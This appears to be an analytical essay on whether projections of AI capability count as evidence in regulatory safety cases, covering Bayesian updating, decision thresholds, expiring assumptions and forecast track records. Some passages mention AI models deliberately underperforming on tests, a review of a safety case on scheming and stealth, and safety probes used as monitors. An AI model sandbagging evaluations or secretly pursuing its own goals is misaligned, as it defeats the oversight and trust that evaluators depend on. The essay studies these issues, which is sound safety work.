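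P(H | D, M, O) = P(H | D, M)

The output therefore makes no difference to how probable the reviewer should think the claim is. D and M together determine O, so the reviewer could already be certain of O, and learning something already certain can't change a probability. In Parker's example, people who know their height, their weight and the formula for body mass index gain no genuinely new knowledge when someone tells them the result. If the projection model uses random numbers, D and M don't fully determine O, but the equation still holds because the random numbers have no connection with H.

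M only describes the structure, so conditioning on M doesn't mean assuming the structure is correct. A reviewer may know that the developer fitted a straight line and still think the line will probably fail. That doubt is already part of P(H | D, M), and seeing the line's output shouldn't reduce it.

The equation matters most when several reports use the same data. Suppose a sceptical reviewer gives H a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The developer's test scores are three times as likely if H is true as if it is false, so they raise the odds to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. The developer then submits three reports based on those scores: its own trend line, a consultant's simulation and a forecast by a panel of experts. A reviewer who wrongly treats the reports as independent multiplies the odds by three for each one.

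| Reports counted as separate evidence | Odds that H is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Two | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Three | 27 to 9 | 75% |

The reviewer first thought the claim was probably false and now thinks it is probably true, although testers have measured nothing new since the first report. Three alarming reports could exaggerate a danger in the same way.

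Real reports would rarely overlap completely. The consultant may have chosen a similar structure without seeing the developer's, which would be weak evidence that the choice was reasonable. The experts may know about tools that the tests didn't use. The right probability could then be somewhat higher than 25%, but a reviewer would have to find out what went into each report to estimate it. A rule that counts only inputs would make developers provide that information, which is probably the best practical reason for it.

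Expert judgement is harder to reconcile with this view. If a documented judgement is evidence, then so is an expert's written forecast that an AI model will probably stay below the threshold. Defenders can answer that experts often know things they haven't recorded, such as how well an unreleased tool works, whereas a projection model contains only what people put into it. An expert's forecast is therefore evidence to the extent that it reflects knowledge missing from the rest of the safety case.

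### What a regulator can still learn from an output

Few regulators will have all the data, know the full structure and be able to run the calculation. The equation doesn't apply to regulators who lack any of these, and they can learn from an output. Parker's meteorologist lacks the recent weather observations and much of the specialist physics behind the forecast of 41°C, but knows that the system has almost always predicted the city's summer highs to within a few degrees. Parker adds that in some fields every scientist may be in this position, because no one person has all the knowledge that the community has built into its simulations.

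The meteorologist relies on both the system's output, O, and its record of past success, R. The probability P(H | O, R) can be much higher than P(H | R). Even someone who has all the inputs can learn from the record, because it helps show whether the system's structure is trustworthy.

Defenders of the inputs-only view can accept a method's track record as evidence, because the record consists of past forecasts and their outcomes, which are data. A developer could submit the record as evidence for its forecasting method and still present the new forecast as a conclusion. Regulators who lack the data behind a forecast could demand it, and would then have less need to rely on the forecast itself.

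This is a good answer for trend lines, which a reviewer could recalculate in an afternoon, but it is less convincing for large simulations. Mathematicians faced a similar problem in 1976, when Appel and Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. A computer had checked 1,936 configurations over more than 1,000 hours, and nobody could repeat the work by hand. Grünke and Schweer suggest that mathematicians worried less about the length of the proof than about a possible fault in the program or the machine. They conclude that people who use simulations should concentrate on finding and managing errors, since they can't inspect every step.

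A regulator could follow this advice by asking for tests of the code, or by having someone run the simulation with different software. The results would be evidence that the developer had calculated correctly, not evidence about the AI model, and an inputs-only rule would need to allow both kinds of evidence. The rule would also be hard to apply to forecasts from a trained neural network, which Grünke thinks may be opaque in a more fundamental way than simulations are. If nobody can write out the network's reasoning, a reviewer can't assess it as an argument and can only judge the network by its track record.

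### Extinction forecasts and the case for ignoring outputs

Some critics think certain outputs deserve almost no weight, whoever receives them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make this case against estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that "probabilities carry no authority by themselves" and consider three ways forecasters might justify such an estimate.

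Forecasters can reason from similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past closely resembles extinction caused by AI. They can also calculate from a theory. Scientists estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, and use physics to work out how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. There is no equivalent theory for AI. Without either basis, forecasters must rely on their own judgement, and their answers vary widely. In a months-long tournament that began in 2022, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, and forecasting specialists gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more, while a quarter of the specialists put it very close to zero.

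Good forecasting records don't solve the problem, because success at predicting elections shows little about predicting extinction. It is also hard to detect exaggerated estimates of rare events from a forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Reliably showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

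They also argue on political grounds that governments owe reasons to people whose freedom they restrict, and that an unexplained number is not a reason. They therefore want forecasters to explain their process and the evidence they considered, which is close to what an inputs-only rule would require.

One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary. Their argument depends on placing the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, whereas Buhl and colleagues presume that an AI system is unsafe until its developer shows otherwise. Under that presumption, the same doubts would count against a developer who claimed that the yearly risk of catastrophe was below one in ten million. Such a developer would have no close precedents, no established theory and no way to build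 up a meaningful record.

Another reader asked which precautions an extinction estimate assumes. The chance of death by asteroid is lower if people would deflect the asteroid, but they would still need to prepare to do so. For the same reason, developers who estimate risk in a safety case need to state which safeguards they are assuming.

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting can help companies, and that policymakers can use forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on them. A six-month projection of a hacking score therefore falls outside their main objection. But they warn that benchmarks are often a poor guide to real-world effects. When they wrote, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure,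 but thought it meant little because the question defined intelligence by performance in exams.

### Whether the inputs are any safer

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) question test results as well as forecasts. Writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, they argue that a test can show that an AI model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In one study, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. With better scaffolding from another team, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

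The increase from 5% to 71% is about 3.8 in log-odds. The fastest rate of improvement assumed in the earlier example was 1.2 a year, so this one change of scaffolding equalled more than three years of progress at that rate.

Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that tests can reliably forecast the specific abilities of future AI models. Companies often look for precursors, which are weaker abilities that they expect to appear before dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors appear first, and early enough for someone to notice and respond. The gap could be shorter than the time between tests, or one breakthrough could produce the precursor and the dangerous ability at once. A misaligned AI model might also deliberately do badly on a test, or use abilities that testers had failed to find.

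If they are right, counting only inputs as evidence doesn't give a regulator a secure foundation. A score of 30% on a dangerous-capability test shows that the AI model can do at least that well under the test conditions. To treat that score as the model's full ability, a reviewer has to infer that the testers elicited that ability well enough. Inputs can also be wrong or corrupted.

But a failed attempt to find an ability can still be evidence, even if it doesn't establish an upper bound. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI model can do a dangerous task. If testers would discover the ability 80% of the time when it exists, their failure to find it lowers the chance to about 17%. If they would discover it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 41%. Barnett and Thiergart say that such a failure isn't strong evidence on its own, which still allows it to be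 strong evidence when the developer can show how good its testers are.

Barnett and Thiergart also accept that tests could in principle rule out some misuse if testers were better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, perhaps because only the testers can retrain the AI model. They doubt that current tests meet this standard, and they note that the testers' advantage mostly disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Their claims cover only methods that measure an AI model by its behaviour, so better ways of examining its internal workings could change their conclusions.

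### A safety case without projected outputs

A regulator that applied the inputs-only view strictly would not let projections support any claim in a safety case. The developer could still submit test results, records of elicitation, security audits, usage data and documented expert judgements. It could use these to argue that the AI model was safe enough under present conditions. It would have to address later use mainly through commitments, such as testing the model every month, monitoring how people use it, and restricting access if a score passed a set limit.

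Barnett and Thiergart recommend measures of this kind, though they admit they have no adequate answer to the problem. They want outside auditors to have the same access as the developer's staff, and companies to invest much more in security. They also want conservative red lines, meaning test results at which a company must stop development until it can make a stronger case for safety. These red lines would cover predictions about future AI models as well as tests of existing ones, so a forecast could be a reason to stop development even if it could not justify continuing.

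If tests are a month apart, an AI model that scores 30% on one would reach 50% before the next only if it improved at more than eight times the fastest rate in the earlier example. A regulator could reasonably consider that unlikely without knowing which rate was correct. But it would still be making a prediction, and such predictions can fail, as when scaffolding transformed GPT-4 Turbo's score. Relying on the promises also means predicting that the monitors will work and that the company will act on what they find.

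If a company publishes an AI model's weights, it can't restrict access later, whatever the monthly tests show. A strict rule would therefore make it very hard to justify publishing the weights of any AI model that might become dangerous with better tools. It would also rule out targets such as a yearly risk below one in ten million.

The milder rule, which is closer to Beisbart's theory, would let the developer keep the projection as a step in its argument. The developer could claim, for example, that the AI model will stay below the threshold for a year if better tools raise its log-odds by no more than 0.8. The calculation would be easy to check, so the dispute would be about the 0.8 limit. To defend that limit, the developer would need data on how much past tools had helped similar AI models, and a reason to think that the coming year would be no different. A regulator could accept the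 data and the calculation but still reject the safety case because it found that reason too weak.

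## The view that outputs count only under conditions

A regulator could accept a forecast on conditions, a middle position between accepting it as evidence and treating it as a step in an argument. One condition could be a credibility assessment, which regulators in other fields already use. Work on AI safety suggests three more. A regulator could require less support for a forecast of danger than for a forecast of safety. It could admit a forecast only as a declared assumption with an expiry date. Or it could require developers to record their measurements separately from their interpretations. All three are cautious, but they can lead to different decisions about the same AI model.

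### Acting on forecasts of danger

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to require extra safeguards for an AI model. Doing nothing causes a loss of 100 units if the model is dangerous, and requiring safeguards causes a loss of 1 unit if it is harmless. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected loss is 100p without safeguards and 1 − p with them. The regulator should require safeguards when 100p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/101, or about 1%.

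The cut-off depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. It is about 9% if a missed danger is ten times as bad, and 0.1% if it is a thousand times as bad. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the harm, a cut-off of 1% rises to about 2%.

In the running example, the AI model scores 30% and the threshold is 50%. The developer assumes the slow rate of improvement and forecasts a score of 46% in a year. A reviewer thinks the developer is probably right but sees a 5% chance of the fast rate, which would take the score to 59%. That 5% chance of crossing the threshold is five times the 1% cut-off, so the reviewer should want safeguards despite mostly believing the forecast.

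A better calculation wouldn't necessarily help the developer. Suppose its projection model gives no chance of crossing, but there is a 5% chance that the model's structure is wrong, in which case the chance of crossing is 50%. The overall chance is then 2.5%. To get below 1%, the developer would need to be more than 98% sure that the structure is right, and few AI forecasters could defend that much confidence. This is the best reason for a rule that a projection of safety can't justify release by itself. The developer would need other support, such as restricted access or close monitoring.

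Recital (g) of the EU Code leans toward the same view, and companies sometimes do too. For example, OpenAI treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as having "High" capability in biology and applied the matching safeguards. That wording doesn't commit OpenAI to saying the model had reached the threshold.

Test results have a similar asymmetry. Barnett and Thiergart argue that they can show that a system has an ability but not that it lacks one. For a similar reason, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests. Forecasts lack this asymmetry, since a forecast of 59% doesn't demonstrate a dangerous ability and a forecast of 46% doesn't demonstrate safety. For projections, the case for different treatment depends mainly on the consequences of being wrong.

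Critics can object that this is inconsistent, because a method too weak to support release should also be too weak to support restrictions. Most of this objection fails under the decision rule, because the reviewer gives the method the same credence in both cases and compares one probability of danger with one cut-off, 1%. Release requires a probability below that cut-off, which a mediocre method can rarely establish, while restrictions require only a probability above it.

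The objection does succeed against a method that would predict danger whether or not the danger was real. A reviewer who had already estimated a 3% chance of danger should still want safeguards because of that estimate, but the regulator shouldn't cite the forecast as its reason for requiring them.

A low cut-off also rewards people who exaggerate. If a reviewer puts the danger at 0.5%, an alarm that is only three times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not raises that estimate to about 1.5%, which is enough to change the decision. A rival company or a campaign group could supply such an alarm fairly easily. If anyone may claim that a disaster would cost a million times as much as a precaution, even a one-in-a-million chance becomes a reason to act.

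Regulators can limit this problem by matching the strength of the evidence they require to the burden of the precaution. If an extra month of testing imposes a burden of one unit, a 1% chance of danger justifies it. If a year's ban imposes 20 units, the cut-off is 20/120, or about 17%. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that developers who act on limited evidence are more likely to choose measures that backfire, but that they can't wait for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe. The paper proposes deferring work on risks that would require advances not yet in sight, partly because mitigations are easier to design once people know how a capability will arise.

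The rule also needs someone to set the costs. Like Buhl and colleagues, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) puts the burden of proof on developers, and it keeps it there for as long as the technology is in use. That settles who must produce the evidence, but a regulator still has to decide how much is enough.

### Assumptions that expire

A regulator could instead let a developer rely on a reassuring forecast for a limited time if the developer declares it as an assumption, states when it expires, names a measurement that would reveal an error, and agrees on a result that triggers a review. This would settle the ambiguity in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, where one estimate seemed to be both evidence and assumption.

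*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions developers would have to declare. It gives three for tests of an existing AI model: that the testers considered every relevant threat, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that elicitation was good enough. It gives seven for forecasts about future models. Four of these concern threats and precursors. The other three are that the gap between precursor and danger is wide enough for testers to notice, that forecasters are tracking everything that improves capabilities, and that their forecasts are accurate.

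Under their proposal, developers would publish these assumptions with a justification for each, unless publication would be dangerous. Outside experts would review them. If the justifications were inadequate, nobody could draw conclusions about the AI model beyond the specific tests, and regulators could halt development. Regulators could also halt it if tests showed a high enough probability of danger. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability".

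That is a demanding standard, and Barnett and Thiergart thought developers couldn't meet it for several of the assumptions. Forecasters had no track record in 2024, and they might not have many more generations of AI models to build one on before the models became dangerous. An expiry date makes the standard easier to meet, because a claim about the next four months is easier to defend than one about the next year.

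Aviation engineers use short terms for a similar reason. Airliners need a rate of catastrophic failure no higher than about one in a billion flight hours, and testing one aircraft for that long would take about 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* how engineers manage without such a test. After n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about 50%. But engineers who were already 95% confident that the system had no critical faults can expect another 10n hours without a failure. On the first day, they also need assurance for only the first few aircraft and the first few months, rather than the whole life of the fleet. They can then use that operating experience to justify the next period.

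Safety engineers call a case they keep updating in this way a dynamic safety case. AI developers can copy the short terms more easily than the 95% confidence, which comes from a detailed understanding of the design. Attackers' tools also keep improving, while an aircraft's software stays the same between updates, so four months without an incident are weaker evidence about the next four for an AI developer than for an aircraft operator.

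The term for the AI model that scores 30% has to allow for errors in the test as well as in the forecast. With 100 tasks, the true score could be as high as 39%. At the fastest assumed rate, an AI model starting at 39% would reach 50% in about four and a half months, so a cautious regulator might set a term of four months.

The developer could retest the AI model each month with the best available tools, and a score of 35% could trigger a review. If the suite understates the model's ability as badly as the confidence interval allows, a measured 35% means a true score of about 44%. At the fastest rate, the model would then reach the threshold in roughly two months. A rise from 30% to 35% is only five more tasks out of 100, but the developer can measure that rise more precisely than the margin of error suggests if it uses the same tasks each time. METR notes that errors in its time horizon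 estimates are highly correlated across AI models, because many of them come from the choice of tasks. A monthly trigger would not warn of a sudden jump like the one new scaffolding produced in GPT-4 Turbo.

METR's six-month assessment of OpenAI's models had a term and a table of declared assumptions. It lacked a trigger, though METR hoped to work with developers on ways to catch breaks in the trend early. The indicator also changed during the term, when METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours. The longer tasks made the suite better at measuring the range that mattered, but a 20-hour horizon on the new suite might not mean the same as one on the old suite. After this revision, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that growth had reached a factor of ten a year. A developer whose safety case assumed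 the older rate should have reviewed that case, and could have run both suites for a while to see how much of the change came from the tasks.

A commenter on *The Evals Gap*, an essay by the AI testing group Apollo Research (2024), proposed a trigger based on the forecast itself. The commenter thought testers could never guarantee how an AI model would behave under future elicitation methods, but could forecast a range of capabilities. If the 95% upper bound of that range crossed a set level, the developer would treat the model differently. To build the forecast, testers would record how much money and labour they had spent on elicitation, predict what ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much would achieve, and allow for how wrong their past predictions had been.

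If 1.2 is the 95% upper bound on the yearly rise in log-odds, the upper bound on the score reaches 50% after 8.5 months, ignoring test error. The proposal therefore also gives the developer an expiry date. But a developer that waits until the bound reaches the threshold accepts a 5% chance that the score has already crossed it. That is reasonable only if a missed danger is no more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is 100 times as bad, the developer would need roughly a 99% bound. METR used the 97.5th percentile in its projection, which corresponds to a ratio of 39.

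Apollo Research's essay adds another difficulty: researchers are only beginning to learn how to define clear capability thresholds. In the same discussion, *Why are you sure that effective "evals" can exist even in principle?* objects that black-box tests of an AI model can support only limited kinds of claims. The proposal partly allows for this by giving up on guarantees, but an upper bound calculated from such tests covers only the kinds of error the forecaster thought to include.

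Triggers also work only if someone acts on them. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company "may" test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress outpaces its safety buffer, and it may update its safety cases after release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) asked for more detail on what would make an update necessary. A trigger needs numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), company frameworks sometimes lack them.

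Even a well-designed process can become a formality. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, value safety cases mainly because they encourage people to keep engaging with safety. They warn that without this engagement the work becomes paperwork, as a review found after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006. A developer could satisfy the expiry rule by renewing the same assumption every four months without looking at new data.

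### Separating the measurement from its meaning

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, sets rules for using evidence in a safety case. Engineers first use the evidence to support a claim about "something measured", for example, that they ran certain tests and got certain results. They then use that claim to support another about "something useful", for example, that the program contains no unreachable code. For this second step, they must cite a theory that explains why the measurement supports the useful claim.

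Their best illustration comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. It counted the bullet holes in planes that returned from combat and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Because these planes had survived, the counts showed where a plane could take damage and still fly home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting armour where there were no holes, even though the counts seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. Someone who had written down exactly what the Air Force measured would have been more likely to notice that the data left out the planes that were lost. AI forecasters leave a similar gap if they fit a trend to publicly released models and use it to predict what companies have internally.

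The method also offers a way to resolve the dispute about whether outputs are evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to do complex reasoning, such as checking a program against its specification, outside the safety case and to supply the result as evidence. A developer could treat a projection the same way. The measured claim would be that a certain curve fitted to certain scores gives 46% in a year, and the calculation fully supports that. Supporting the useful claim, that the AI model will stay below 50%, would require a theory of how tools improve scores. An industry body could develop such a theory once and state the conditions for using it, and each developer would then have to show that it met those conditions. Nobody yet has a theory of AI progress good enough for this.

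Evidence also has to distinguish the claim from its opposite. The *Assurance 2.0* manifesto gives the example of an oracle, a tool that decides whether a program has passed its tests. Engineers had checked the oracle thoroughly on the previous version of the program, but the requirements had since changed. Without more information, the result of that check was equally likely whether or not the oracle worked for the new version, so it had no value as evidence. A rate of improvement measured on older AI models would be just as weak if new models responded differently to new tools.

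Bloomfield and Rushby require the finished case to leave no credible doubt that could change the decision. The running example does not meet this standard because reviewers can defend two rates of improvement that lead to opposite conclusions.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the hacking template by Goemans and colleagues. In one illustrative step, the measured claim is that no new type of cyberattack has ever caused more than $1 billion in losses within seven days of its detection. The useful claim is that no new type of attack made possible by AI will do so. The inference from the first claim to the second is a projection, and writing it as a separate step makes it easy to challenge. One could object, for instance, that AI might help attackers do more damage in the first week than any have done before.

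They also calculated that, for a fragment of the argument with seven independent parts that must all be true, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). They expected such confidence to be especially hard to reach for judgements about the future. If one part is a forecast that deserves 82% confidence, as in the earlier Bayesian example, confidence in the whole can't exceed 82%, however good the other six parts are. Separate lines of argument for the same claim could raise that confidence.

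These figures are more useful for finding weak points than for measuring safety. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in such cases and got implausible results from all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby think their method avoids the problem because they first check that the argument is logically sound, but they had not yet tried it on Graydon and Holloway's examples.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how the separation can work without numbers. It examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers found that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked expert-level stealth on the tasks the company had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth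 in actual use. They gave the same two ratings for situational awareness, the model's grasp of its own circumstances.

The reviewers found other faults in the theory connecting the tests to safety. Google DeepMind had argued that an AI model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm under normal oversight. The reviewers cited the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 as a counterexample, because one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. They also wanted the company to justify how long its safety case would stay valid, since the company was trying to build some of the abilities that would undermine the case. The review took about four person-months, which is a long time for a developer that wants to release an AI model quickly.

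### Three rules, one AI model

The rules give different answers for the AI model that scores 30%. The table is based on the assumption that a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Condition | The developer forecasts 46% and asks to release for a year | An outside group forecasts 59% | The developer asks to publish the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| More caution about forecasts of safety | No release on the forecast alone | Safeguards, if the forecast leaves the chance of crossing above about 1% | No release on the forecast alone |
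| Assumptions that expire | Release for four months, with monthly tests and a review at 35% | The same terms, which already allow for the fast rate | No release, because nobody could act on a trigger |
| Measurement separate from meaning | The year-long claim fails until the developer supports its rate | The claim of danger is also unproven until the group supports its rate | The answer depends on support for the rate, as with any release |

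The rules differ most clearly on the outside group's forecast. A regulator that separates measurement from meaning holds the group to the same standard of proof as the developer. That is fair to both, but unlike a cost ratio or an expiry date, it gives the regulator no guidance on what to do while neither has met the standard.

Those two can still conflict. A four-month release also relies on a forecast that tools won't improve much faster than the fastest assumed rate. If a reviewer sees a 3% chance that they will, the 1% cut-off rules out even the short release. But monthly tests and the power to withdraw the AI model should reduce the harm from a missed danger. If they cut that harm from 100 units to 20, the cut-off rises to 1/21, or nearly 5%, and the regulator can approve the four-month release. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so for them the harm stays at 100 units and the same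 3% chance is too high.

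## How accurate AI projections have been

A reviewer can best estimate the chance of unexpectedly fast progress, say 3%, from how often similar projections have missed before. Under the EU Code, companies should also consider historical accuracy when they set a safety margin. Most AI forecasting records cover only a year or two, but that is long enough to show that some kinds of projection are much more accurate than others.

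### How to score a projection

The simplest measure of a forecast's accuracy is its error, the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If a developer forecasts that an AI model will score 46% on a suite of dangerous tasks and it scores 52%, the forecast was six points too low, a difference of about 0.24 in log-odds. If the forecast is 93% and the score is 99%, the error is also six points, but the difference in log-odds is 2.0, about eight times as large. A reviewer who compares errors in percentage points can therefore badly misjudge forecasts near 0% or 100%.

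Many forecasters also give a range, and a reviewer can check how often outcomes fall inside it. A 90% interval should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. Checking this takes many forecasts, because intervals that contain only 80% of outcomes in the long run still have a 38% chance of containing at least nine of the next ten.

Coverage alone also doesn't show the direction of the misses. Out of a hundred 90% intervals, about ten should miss, with five outcomes above the interval and five below. If all ten are above, coverage is still 90%, but outcomes have exceeded the upper limit twice as often as they should have. For a claim that an AI model will stay below a threshold, only the misses above the interval are dangerous.

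Statisticians can score forecasts so that errors in one direction count more than errors in the other. For a forecast of the 98th percentile, a measure called pinball loss adds a penalty of 0.98 for each point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.02 for each point by which it falls short. It therefore penalizes forecasting too low 49 times as heavily as forecasting too high by the same amount, which suits a regulator who thinks a missed danger is about 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

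A score also needs to be reported with how far the forecast extended beyond its data, because a good record over three months is weak support for a three-year forecast. Simple hit rates leave out most of this. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, usefully grades its own predictions in public. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. But how good a 48% hit rate is depends on how bold the predictions were, and the rate doesn't show how far off the failed ones were.

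### Scaling relations

Developers choose how much computation to use for pretraining, so they would like to know what scores to expect from it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using thousands of AI models with published weights. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of computation, so that only 2% of models should score above the curve. They fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next three months.

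On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new AI models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin is wide, because only 2% of models were supposed to score above the curve, and an error of two points could mean that 4% did or that none did. On the hardest mathematics benchmark, the curve was too low because developers kept getting better results from the same computation. The average calibration error across the six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computation.

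Zhang and colleagues tested each curve only within the range of computation they had fitted it to. Their results are good evidence that, for some abilities, such a curve can stay accurate for three months, but they provide little evidence about its accuracy for a training run ten times larger than any before it.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, extrapolated probe performance to larger AI models. A safety probe is a small classifier that reads an AI model's internal activations and flags, for example, a harmful request. A developer whose safety case relies on a probe would want to know how well it will work on the next AI model. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 AI models from five families, using up to a million labelled examples for each. They measured each probe's error as the chance that it ranks a harmless example above a harmful one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a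 perfect probe gives 0.

With plenty of labels, the error followed a power law:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

Wu and Wei fitted laws relating error to model size for the smaller AI models in each family, then recorded a prediction for the next larger model before measuring it, so they couldn't adjust the curve to suit the answer. The predictions came within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. For probes that detect false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, the fitted law was error = 0.15 × N^−0.22, where N is the model's size in billions of parameters, so doubling the size cut the error by about 14%.

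A miss of 0.02 is more serious for a larger AI model, whose error is lower to begin with. In the Qwen2.5 example, the error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest, so 0.02 is about a ninth of the first figure and more than a third of the second. The projections also didn't extend far, since each Qwen2.5 model is on average a little over twice the size of the one before. Developers can't assume that error will fall at the same rate in their models as in a competitor's, since three doublings in size would cut it by 56% in the Qwen3.5 family but by only 20% in Ministral-3.

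### Why training loss is easier to predict than task performance

Pretraining loss is averaged over a very large number of word predictions, so many small improvements add up to a smooth curve. A task score, however, usually counts only complete successes. If a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, an AI model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task in about 0.5% of attempts. At 95% accuracy per step it will succeed about 8% of the time, and at 99% about 60% of the time. A forecaster who tracked only the task score would see almost no progress and then a jump, even though accuracy per step had improved steadily.

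Later training adds another source of error because, as Kaplan noted, loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models fresh from pretraining were already close to the best scores developers later reached on knowledge tests, but far below them on mathematics and following instructions. Loss is therefore likely to predict what an AI model knows better than how well it can carry out a long attack.

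Progress on one test also gives little warning about progress on another. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that someone in 2013 might have been able to estimate speech recognition scores for 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension scores would rise sharply after 2016. A developer who wants to forecast a model's hacking ability from its loss needs data on hacking itself, but by the time a test has produced a long trend, AI models have often almost mastered it.

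### Forecasts of test scores

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd 2026). He reports that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting) were furthest off, while AI experts did somewhat better. Many of the forecasts come from a panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

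| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
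| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, but his forecast was still 62 points too low. He had not expected a score of 97% until 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and rose by about 3.2 in log-odds in roughly nine months, more than three times the fastest rate assumed for the hypothetical AI model that scores 30%. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of the FrontierMath gain came from new AI models and the hypothetical rate covers only better tools. But a developer whose safety claim extends to its next AI model has to forecast the gains from both new models and better tools.

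Todd attributes his inaccurate forecasts to two mistakes. First, after progress sped up in 2024, he often placed his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the new one, in case the new one didn't last. Second, he thought in raw percentage points. At the bottom of the scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he treated it as more like a rise from 10% to 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

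Low benchmark scores can hide substantial progress. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in early 2026, and that Claude Fable 5 reached 88% that June.

One group of forecasters did much better over a single year. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, compares a survey's median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. If the developer's forecast of 46% on its dangerous-task suite were also 20 points too low, the AI model would score 66%,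 above the 50% threshold.

Time horizon alone can't explain the difference in accuracy. The survey's median respondent expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while Todd expected only 32% a year later. A regulator who saw only one of these forecasts would have had little idea how much well-informed people disagreed.

The largest miss was in research mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

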